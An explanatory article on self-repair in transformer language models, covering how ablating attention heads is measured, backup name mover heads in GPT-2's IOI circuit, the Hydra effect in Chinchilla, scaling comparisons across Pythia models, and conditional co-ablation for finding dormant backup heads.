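# Self-repair in transformers after attention heads are ablated

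## Attention heads, ablation and how self-repair is measured

In self-repair, the remaining parts of a language model partly compensate for a part that researchers have disabled. Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, contain hundreds or thousands of attention heads, small units that move information from one place in a text to another. A researcher can disable one head during a computation and compare the model's prediction with the one it makes when intact. The prediction often changes less than the head's own contribution would suggest, because later components change their outputs in a way that offsets part of the loss.

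These experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the individual parts of a trained network do. Ablating a part, or disabling it, is one of the field's basic methods. Self-repair makes this method less reliable, since a head may look unimportant only because other components made up for its loss. Self-repair is also odd because it looks like a waste of parameters. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The Hydra Effect*, it protects a model against a kind of damage that never occurs in ordinary use.

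### What a head reads and writes

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. At each position, the model starts with a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token there and its place in the sequence. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the work on self-repair. The model's layers add further vectors to it in turn, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and every component reads from it and adds its result back.

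Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP layer. In the notation of Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, with *x* for the stream as it enters the layer:

*x*′ = *x* + Attn(*x*)

next *x* = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

Some models, including the Pythia family, feed the same *x* to both parts and add both results. In these models, only the final normalization comes after a head in the last layer.

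Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel (GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each). A head's query and key matrices determine where it attends. The query matrix turns the residual stream at the current position into a query vector, and the key matrix turns the stream at each position up to and including the current one into a key vector. The dot product of the query with each key gives that position a score, and a softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to one. The head's value and output matrices determine what it writes. The value matrix turns the stream at each of those positions into a value vector, the head averages these vectors using the attention weights, and the output matrix converts the average into a vector as wide as the residual stream, which is added to the stream.

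In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They found a few attention heads that, at the final "to", put more than half of their attention on "Mary" and write a vector that raises the score of "Mary" as the next token.

The outputs of the attention heads in a layer add together, and no head takes the output of another head in the same layer as input. Removing one head therefore leaves the outputs of the others in that layer unchanged, so any compensation has to come from later in the network.

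An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small) takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that result. What a component adds need not be new material. Elhage and colleagues noticed early on that some neurons and heads seem to write the negative of something already in the stream and so delete it. Patrawala and colleagues have since found that in five of seven families of open models each layer's output partly opposes the output of the layer just before it. They saw this in ordinary runs, with nothing ablated. (GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions.)

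Before a component reads the stream, LayerNorm rescales the vector by its size. Many newer models use a simpler version, RMSNorm. The same step happens once more at the end, and the unembedding matrix then converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so many studies track a logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 such sentences. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

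### Frozen weights and a one-way pass

Self-repair involves no relearning, because the model's weights stay frozen throughout. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure in which a gate multiplies each component's output by one or zero before it enters the residual stream. This changes activations but not learned parameters, so every later component computes the same function as before the ablation, but on a different input.

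Computation also runs in only one direction within a forward pass, the run from input tokens to logits. Each layer operates once and reads only what earlier layers have written at its own position and earlier ones, so no layer can respond to an error in the output. McGrath and colleagues rely on this one-way order when they compare an ablated run with an intact one, because a layer not downstream of the ablation contributes exactly the same in both. When a model generates text, it runs again for each new token with its earlier output as part of the input, but self-repair is measured on one prediction at a time.

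If a head in layer 10 contributes more after a researcher ablates a head in layer 9, the increase must come from a change in the layer 10 head's input vector, because its weights are fixed.

### Three ways to remove a head

A transformer component has no "off" value. Oskin (2026) notes in *Through the Looking Glass* that an ablation must replace the component's output with something, and that the architecture gives no reason to prefer one replacement over another. Three replacements are common.

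Zero ablation, the simplest option, replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues caution that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset. If a head always writes roughly the same large vector plus a small part that varies with the text, zeroing its output removes both.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) contrasts this with zero ablation, which removes both the average and the variation around it, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. What mean ablation removes therefore depends on which texts are averaged. Wang and colleagues used sentences built on the same templates but with three unrelated names, so the average preserved the grammar but not the information about which name was the right answer.

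Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output the same head produced on a different input. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, took the replacement from unrelated text of the kind the model was trained on. The method is attractive because it inserts a vector the head actually produces, but a single replacement can be unrepresentative. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found substantial variation among them.

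The choice of ablation method matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation of the units most responsive to grammatical agreement. In Llama, Mistral and three other models, the accuracy losses under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 or more, but in GPT-2 the correlation was only 0.541. The models with close agreement have average activations near zero, so the two methods substitute nearly the same values, whereas GPT-2's averages are often far from zero. This is a concern because the literature relies heavily on GPT-2. The choice seems to matter less for components with very large contributions. Oskin removed such components from a newly trained model with GPT-2's architecture, and the effects on the model's predictions under all three methods agreed to within seven percentage points.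 Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat all three methods as different strengths of one intervention.

### Direct effect and total effect

The residual stream is a sum, and that makes it possible to divide a logit among the components that produced it. Hold the final LayerNorm's divisor at the value it had in the intact run, and the step from stream to logit becomes linear. The logit of a token is then a constant plus one term for each component:

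logit = *b* + *w*·*c*₁ + *w*·*c*₂ + … + *w*·*c*ₙ

Here *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the vectors the components wrote, and *w* is the direction in the stream that raises this token's logit. Each term *w*·*c* is one component's direct effect, which counts only what that component's own output adds to the logit.

McGrath and colleagues define the same quantity, the direct effect, through an experiment. They replace one component's output, reset every other component to its value in the intact run, and record the change in the logit. To measure the total effect, they replace the output and let everything downstream change in response.

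A head can matter a great deal without any direct effect on the model's output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that later heads may amplify or cancel what a head wrote, and that an MLP layer may turn an output unrelated to the answer into one that is related to it. The direct path excludes these effects. Heads in early layers affect the model's output mostly in such indirect ways.

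McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablation did less damage than the direct effect predicts. They had expected at least as much, because ablation removes the head's own contribution and also deprives later components of something they might have used. As a simple check, Oskin ranked the components of his model by their contribution to a predicted token, removed the top 4, 16 or 64, and compared the fall in the token's logit with the sum of the removed contributions. The logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of that sum.

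### The formula

Rushing and Nanda turn the shortfall into a number:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit, the total effect, is the logit of the correct next token in the ablated run minus its logit in the intact run. ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. After a resample ablation, the head's output is unrelated to the current text, so its new direct effect is usually close to zero and ΔDE is roughly the negative of the original direct effect.

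In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.2, but it would have fallen by 0.5 if later parts of the network had not responded. Self-repair is therefore about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the later parts made up for about 60 percent of the loss.

The result can also be negative, or larger than the direct effect. The table sets the published example beside four invented cases.

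| Head's direct effect | ΔDE | Δlogit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation (the published example) |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial compensation for a head that lowered the logit |

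Overcorrection means that the model gives the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it. Rushing and Nanda observed this on individual tokens. They use "downstream breakage" for a negative value when the head's direct effect was positive, which means that later components do worse without the head and the damage exceeds its direct effect. As the last row shows, the sign alone doesn't indicate whether later components compensated. When a head lowers the correct token's logit, removing the head should raise it, so compensation gives a negative value.

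The formula measures the combined effect of self-repair and the loss of the head's indirect effects. Suppose an early head has no direct effect, and ablating it lowers the logit by 2. The formula then gives a self-repair of −2. Later components may have prevented a further drop of 1, but the formula cannot separate that repair from the lost indirect effects. It suits late heads best because they act mostly on the output. Rushing and Nanda call the focus on direct effects a strong limitation of their study.

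A typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a small share of tokens, and expressing self-repair as a percentage of a direct effect near zero gives absurd figures. Rushing and Nanda therefore often report averages over the 2 percent of tokens on which a head's direct effect is highest.

The final normalization also complicates measurement. Removing components tends to shrink the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, and logits can rise for reasons that have little to do with the token under study. Oskin found that on GPT-2, removing a prediction's main contributors could even appear to help it when judged by the raw logit. He instead measures the margin over the strongest competing token, while Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit from every logit. Both methods cancel a shift that all tokens share, but not a proportional stretching of the logits, which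 the formula still counts as self-repair.

### From the measurement to its causes

Rushing and Nanda break total self-repair down by where it arises. They add up the changes in direct effect of all later heads, then those of all later MLP layers, and attribute the remainder to the final LayerNorm. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) use a similar breakdown for sentences like the one about Mary and John. They zeroed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the difference between the two names. Heads that normally suppress the right name accounted for 0.32 of this, because they now suppressed it less. All other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

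Such a breakdown shows where the compensation occurs, but not why. If a head's contribution rises by 0.3, the head may have been inactive before the ablation, or it may already have been counteracting something that the ablation removed.

Researchers have offered four explanations for self-repair, which are not mutually exclusive. First, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe dormant backups, heads that do little in the intact model and take over when the heads that normally do the job are missing. Second, several heads may be able to do the same job, with the later ones doing less of it in the intact model only because an earlier one has already done it. Third, some components may make the predicted token less likely in response to what earlier heads have written, and stop doing so when those heads are ablated. Fourth, the ablation itself may create much of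 the effect, through normalization or by forcing the network into internal states that no real text would produce.

A remaining question is whether any of these effects is regulation, meaning that the model senses departures from a set value and acts against them, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Rushing and Nanda write that when they first came across self-repair, they "assumed that models were intentionally self-repairing", but they later found that part of it was a side effect of LayerNorm. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components they studied respond to the ablated signal in the same fixed proportion as in the intact model, rather than switching on after ablation.

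## The main findings: backup name movers, the Hydra effect and self-repair on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues unexpectedly found self-repair in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small handles one kind of sentence. They had identified the attention heads that supply the name "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John. When they removed the heads that did the final copying, the model still strongly preferred "Mary". Later researchers looked for self-repair in larger models, on other tasks, and on the ordinary text that language models learn from.

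### The IOI circuit

The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". A model can solve it by listing the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. These heads form a circuit, a set of components that together account for a behavior.

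The team worked backward from the output using a method they named path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect only one route, such as the direct path to the final logits or the path into a later head's queries. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" shrank, the head had been increasing it through that route.

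The paper numbers heads by layer and then by position within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. The circuit works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads (0.1, 3.0 and the less precise 0.10) attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads (5.5, 6.9 and the less clear-cut 5.8 and 5.9) supply a similar signal by another route. They attend to the word after the first "John", which they can locate because previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) have recorded there which word came before it.
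2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on. The "S" stands for the subject, John. The signal changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. Also at the final "to", the name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the second step by giving the model S-inhibition outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now had the higher logit, by almost as large a margin as "Mary" had before. For the third step, they calculated what a name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. In more than 95 percent of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20 percent for an average head.

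Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they hedge the prediction, which would limit the training loss when the model is wrong. These groups add up to 18 heads. The other eight are the backups, which path patching on the intact model had not identified.

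### What happened when the name movers were gone

Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies, and Wang and colleagues wanted to check whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated the three they had found, all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, even though these heads had the largest positive direct effects on it.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching in the ablated model to see which heads now affected the logits directly. Heads that had contributed a little before the ablation had become the main contributors. The researchers excluded those that already had another role in the circuit, since some S-inhibition heads were now also raising the logit difference directly. They applied a cutoff of 2 percent, which they describe as arbitrary, and called the remaining eight heads backup name mover heads.

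| Backup heads | Behavior in the intact model |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend and write much like the name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John", and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" |

The backup name movers all stood out once the name movers were ablated, but they are a varied group. Only half of them look like spare name movers, and head 11.2 favors the wrong name in the intact model.

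The two negative heads also changed. Head 10.7 began to raise the logit difference, and the other head lowered it less than before. So in this first known case of self-repair, some heads added more support for "Mary" while others subtracted less. Wang and colleagues wrote that the reason and the mechanism were unclear, though they suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

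A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads reproduced the intact model's performance about as well as the 26-head circuit, but it matched the model much less closely after both lost some of their heads. Wang and colleagues therefore required a circuit to respond to ablations in the same way as the full model, a criterion they called completeness. Their own circuit did well when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the worst combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, 87 percent of the original logit difference. This means that even with the backups included, the circuit omits something the model can use when damaged.

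Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and found a somewhat larger loss. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11 percent. The combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so they were already contributing before the removal, at least as a group.

The circuit does not seem specific to GPT-2. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced how Pythia models perform the same task at many points in training. Name mover heads appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training across model sizes. The heads doing a particular job sometimes changed later, but the overall procedure stayed the same. Unlike in GPT-2, Pythia's name-suppressing heads helped with the task, because they lowered the logit of the wrong name. Compensation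 by these heads may therefore look different in Pythia.

### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues had asked whether such compensation occurs outside their special case. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind came across it while trying to automate ablation studies. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of the company's Chinchilla language model and prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

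"The Hydra Effect" resample-ablated an entire attention or MLP layer at a time, much more than Wang and colleagues had removed at once. It measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's most likely token before and after the ablation, to see which later layers changed their contribution and by how much.

In McGrath and colleagues' main example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP layers had a smaller effect than before, including some that had been lowering the predicted token's logit and now lowered it less. When ablating one attention layer makes another contribute more, McGrath and colleagues call it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

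*The Hydra Effect* says in a footnote that the name is not quite accurate. The mythical Hydra came out of each cut stronger, whereas in the model sometimes only one head grows in importance, and the total effect shrinks on average. The experiment removed whole layers, so it could not show which individual heads took over.

McGrath and colleagues called these first examples "largely anecdotal" and then ablated every layer on all 1,209 prompts. For each ablation, they summed the changes in direct effect across all later layers and compared the total with the ablated layer's own contribution. Finally, they fitted a straight line to the results for each layer.

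The fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92 percent of the variance. On prompts where that layer had contributed more, the later layers compensated more. The 92 percent measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the damage was repaired. The slope of the line gives the amount of repair, and it was below one at every layer after the thirteenth. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later components restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

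The relationship did not hold in the earliest or latest layers. Early layers affect the output almost entirely through later layers, so comparing the damage from ablating them with their direct effect does not capture that damage. Few layers follow the last ones, so little of the network can compensate when those are ablated.

The source of the compensation also changed with the depth of the ablated layer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, later attention layers accounted for a considerably larger share of the response. By layer 22 the MLP layers' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers subtracting less from the logit. So the 92 percent figure, the paper's best-known number, comes from a layer where very little of the response is a Hydra effect in the original sense, in which one attention layer takes over from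 another. The paper sometimes uses the name for the MLP response as well.

A small model in the paper shows why the difference matters. Suppose an output *y* is the sum of an early component's contribution *x* and a later component's response *f*:

*y* = *x* + *f*

Let *x* be the earlier component's output, *f* the later component's output, and *y* = *x* + *f*. Suppose *x* normally equals some value *u* and the ablation sets it to zero. There are two simple ways for *y* to stay the same after the ablation. If *f* = −*x*, the later component always cancels the earlier one, and *y* is zero with or without the ablation. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure. If instead *f* is zero when *x* is intact and *u* when *x* is ablated, *y* equals *u* in both cases, which they call self-repair. Measuring only *y* would show no effect of the ablation either way, although the later component is active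 before the ablation in erasure and only after it in self-repair. Real layers do neither perfectly, but McGrath and colleagues found both patterns useful for describing their results.

Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so the effect does not require dropout. However, the study covered only one model and one kind of prompt. McGrath and colleagues asked how often the effect would occur across the full range of text a model trains on, and whether the same heads would compensate each time.

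### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda took up the first of these questions in 2024. They ablated one head at a time on text from The Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books, code and other material used to train the Pythia models. They tested models including GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. For the Pythia and GPT-2 models, they generally used a million tokens. They measured the logit of the token that actually came next, whereas McGrath and colleagues had used the model's top prediction.

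A name mover has a name to copy in every IOI sentence, but nothing useful to copy in most stretches of a novel or a computer program. Rushing and Nanda therefore report many of their averages only over the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect is highest, or 20,000 tokens out of a million.

The filter ensures that there is something to repair, but it also means that the averages cover only the unusual tokens on which a head does most to raise the correct token's logit. They exclude tokens on which the head lowers that logit, so the method gives little information about what a negative head mainly does. Rushing and Nanda also note that selecting tokens this way exaggerates the part of self-repair that comes from the final LayerNorm.

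With the filter in place, self-repair appeared in many heads in the later layers, across model families and sizes. It also appeared without the filter. In Pythia-1B, the average drop in the logit over the full million tokens was smaller than the direct effect for many heads, even in the last layer, where only normalization can respond to the ablation.

The repair was usually partial, so ablating a head typically left a small but noticeable loss. The amount of repair also varied so much from head to head that Rushing and Nanda rejected any general rule, such as one that all late heads are repaired by 70 percent.

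Repair varied even more between individual tokens. For four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda plotted the direct effect against the change in the logit on 5,000 tokens. Two of the heads, 22.11 and 20.6, showed repair on average, but on some tokens the repair was far smaller than the head's direct effect, and on others the network overcorrected. A third head, 20.14, had sizeable direct effects, but these showed no clear relationship to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda took this to mean that the network may repair the direct effects of some heads almost completely.

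They had thought that direct and total effects might be only loosely related in the Chinchilla study because removing a whole layer is drastic, but removing single heads did not give cleaner results. The very regular compensation at Chinchilla's layer 23 may be partly due to the prompts, which all ask for a fact in much the same form, while The Pile mixes many kinds of text. This is still a guess, because nobody has run the two designs on the same model.

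Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that induction heads and previous token heads do not appear to be self-repaired. They suggest that the network may rely on these heads for basic work in every kind of text. The phrase "self-repairing model" overstates their results as a whole. For many late heads, the rest of the network makes up for some of the loss from ablation on the tokens where the head matters most, but the amount is hard to predict for any one token.

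### Does repair weaken in larger models?

Most of these results come from models that are small by current standards. The most systematic comparison of sizes is the November 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues, which again used IOI sentences to test six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they zeroed enough heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, scaling down the last head where necessary. Removing the same number of heads from each model would have made the comparison unfair, because the ten most important heads contribute about 1.3 logits in one model and 3.7 in another. They measured the results on 2,000 new sentences.

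| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Change in logit difference | Share of the loss made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models did slightly better after ablation, while the three largest lost more than half of what the ablated heads had contributed. The change is more abrupt than gradual, with most of it between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. However, there is only one trained model of each size, so some of the pattern could be due to chance differences between training runs.

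Heads can respond to an ablation even when the net repair is small. Gupta and colleagues held the heads that compensated most at their normal outputs, so that they could not react to the damage. This made the loss worse in every model, by about 0.30 logits in the 12-billion-parameter one. They selected 34 such heads in that model but only one in Pythia-1B. They suggest that in large models the response may spread over many heads whose changes partly cancel, but they have not tested this.

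Results from other model families suggest it is too early to conclude that larger models generally repair less. In OPT, a family of open models from Meta, Gupta and colleagues found substantial repair after ablation in both the 125-million and the 6.7-billion-parameter versions. The trend did appear in OPT when they damaged the heads less severely, by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers. In that test, 41 percent of the lost contribution reached the output in the smallest model and 98 percent in the largest. Chinchilla 7B restored about 70 percent of the loss in its middle layers, more than twice the share in the similarly sized Pythia-6.9B. The Chinchilla and Pythia experiments differ in task, ablation method and what they removed, and any of these could explain the gap.

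*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports mean ablations of the five strongest induction heads in several GPT-2 and Pythia models, with the most extreme compensation in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. This seems to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's impression that induction heads are not repaired. The two may still be compatible, because removing five heads can do little harm just because many other heads already do the same work.

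### Which models have been tested

The next table lists the main ablation studies and what each one covered.

| Study | Models | Ablated components | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Name mover heads | IOI sentences |
| McGrath and colleagues | Chinchilla 7B | Whole attention and MLP layers | Factual prompts |
| Rushing and Nanda | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, including Llama-7B | Single heads | The Pile |
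| Gong and colleagues | GPT-2 small and eight models outside the GPT-2 family | Groups of heads | IOI sentences and repeated tokens |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-2 small | One or two MLP neurons in the four larger models | True and false statements, IOI sentences |
| Gupta and colleagues | Pythia 410M to 12B, OPT 125M to 6.7B, GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B | Groups of heads | IOI sentences |

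Of these studies, only Rushing and Nanda's measures self-repair on ordinary text, and its models date from 2019 to 2023. Studies of newer models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 use narrow tasks, chosen because researchers know in advance which components should matter. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers oppose each other in newer models on general text, but this finding can't replace a measurement of self-repair, because the opposition is absent from GPT-2, where the evidence for self-repair is most detailed.

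Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, is the largest model in which anyone has looked for signs of compensation. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. They identified 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) that supplied 80 percent of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. When they replaced each component's output with its output on a question with a different answer, the total effect was only loosely correlated with the direct effect. For the two components with the largest direct effects, the total effect was much smaller than the direct effect.

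The gap is what self-repair would look like, but Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for it. They suggested that later parts of the model might be weakening logits that were too strong, or that mixing activations from two prompts had side effects. They also suspected backup behavior when some results for individual answer letters didn't fit the rest. They did not measure how later components changed, so the largest model in these studies with a measured amount of repair is Pythia-12B.

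*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar effect in MambaVision, an image model that combines attention with another kind of sequence-processing layer. The study compared ablations with random disturbances of the same size and found that the compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. This suggests that the effect is not confined to text or to pure transformers. None of the ablation studies in the table covers a mixture-of-experts model, a common design in which each token passes through only some of the network's MLP blocks. In such a model, an ablation could also change which blocks later layers use, a response that the older models do not have.

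## The view that dormant backup heads take over

The oldest explanation of self-repair is that some heads are held in reserve for a specific job. Wang and colleagues described backup name mover heads this way in 2022. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues wrote that language models exhibit "not just redundancy but actively self-repairing computations". Gong and colleagues, who use the term "dormant backup", make the most detailed case for this view in their 2026 study.

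Unlike redundant heads, which would all do the same job in every run, a backup head would do it only when needed. If GPT-2 small has backup heads, ablating one should do almost no harm while the regular heads are present and much more once they are gone. This change should depend on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. If researchers hold the backup heads at their normal outputs, so that they cannot respond to the ablation, the loss should get worse. Gong and colleagues tested each of these predictions on the IOI circuit.

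### Ablating every head twice

Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of heads that the researcher already knows to be doing the job. Gong and colleagues call this the primary set. For IOI sentences it consists of the three name movers. The method then treats every other head as a candidate backup:

1. Run the intact model and record the logits of all tokens.
2. Ablate the candidate alone and record how the logits change.
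3. Restore the candidate, ablate the whole primary set, and record the logits again as a new baseline.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate the candidate as well, and record how the logits change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

Write *z*(*A*) for the logits after ablating the heads in *A*, with *z*(∅) for the intact model. The score of a candidate *u*, given a primary set *S*, is then

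score(*u*) = *E*[*z*(*S*) − *z*(*S* and *u*)] − *E*[*z*(∅) − *z*(*u*)]

*E* measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. *E* is therefore zero for a change that raises every logit equally, and changes to very unlikely tokens have little effect on it.

A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is. A high score means the head matters more once the primary set is gone. But *E* doesn't account for the direction of a head's effect, so a head that starts to harm the prediction scores as high as one that starts to help it. The score can identify candidate backups, but showing that they repair anything requires other experiments.

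### Why a perfect spare is invisible

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups would escape any method that examines heads one at a time in the intact model. Their example is a toy model in which the right answer needs one unit of support:

support = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Here *q* is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are missing, and *b* is 1 when the backup is running and 0 when it is ablated. In the intact model *q* is 1, so the second term is zero and ablating the backup changes nothing. Small changes to the backup's output also have no effect, so gradient-based estimates of its importance are zero too.

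A useless head could be just as active as the backup without appearing in the formula. While the primary heads are intact, both heads have zero gradient and ablating either one changes nothing, so any score based only on a head's own activity, gradient and ablation effect must give them the same value. Once the primary heads are gone and *q* is 0, ablating the backup removes the whole unit of support, but ablating the useless head still changes nothing.

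The proof shows that such a pair is possible, but it doesn't show that any trained model contains one. It also doesn't cover methods that compare heads with each other, one of which did well on the real backups.

### Finding the backups in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues scored the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small on 96 IOI prompts and checked how well the scores picked out the eight backup heads identified by Wang and colleagues. They report an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

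Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary ablation of one head at a time and 0.665 for the best gradient-based method in the intact model. Ranking heads only by their effect in the damaged model scored 0.758, because it also picks out heads that were already important before the damage. The replacement value made little difference, with scores between 0.941 and 0.974 for zeros, averages, resampled outputs and random noise.

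The top of the ranking is less tidy than the AUC suggests. Only four of the eight backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and about six were in the top 20. (Ordinary ablation put none of them in its top 20.)

The test is also partly circular. Wang and colleagues had picked the eight heads for their influence after the name movers were ablated, so a method that looks for growth after the same ablation is more likely to find them. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little to the answer, and three of them are on the original list. Conditional co-ablation found these five with an AUC of 0.983, which resolves most of the concern about circularity.

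But a much simpler method did almost as well. Gong and colleagues measured how strongly the size of each head's output correlates with that of the name movers across prompts, again with nothing ablated. Ranking heads by this correlation gave 0.93 on the original list and 0.955 on the new one. The real backups thus show detectable signs of their role in the intact model, which a perfect spare need not do.

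### Does it matter which heads are missing?

Gong and colleagues tested whether any serious damage would make the same eight heads more important. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth in the network and in how much their removal harmed the task and changed the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

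Ablations that did more damage did not make the backups stand out either. Removing the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the wrong name, did more than four times as much harm as removing the name movers but gave an AUC of only 0.69. Removing the induction heads did similar harm and gave an AUC of 0.36. All eight backups are in the last three layers, but their position explains little of the pattern. When Gong and colleagues compared them only with other heads in those layers, the AUC was still 0.909. Normalization does not create the pattern either, since the pattern became clearer when they held normalization fixed.

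This is good evidence that the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads, or of something these heads write, rather than to damage in general.

### How much of the repair the backups carry

Removing the name movers took away a direct contribution of 2.52 logits but lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, while the backups' contribution rose by 1.11. If that rise is what protects the prediction, removing both groups should do far more harm than their separate effects suggest. Gong and colleagues found that it does:

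| Ablated heads | Sum of the losses from ablating each head alone | Loss from ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together reduces the logit difference by 1.9 times the amount expected from ablating each head individually. For random sets of the same size, the actual and expected reductions were about equal. Because each group masks the importance of the other, studies that ablate one head at a time can miss both.

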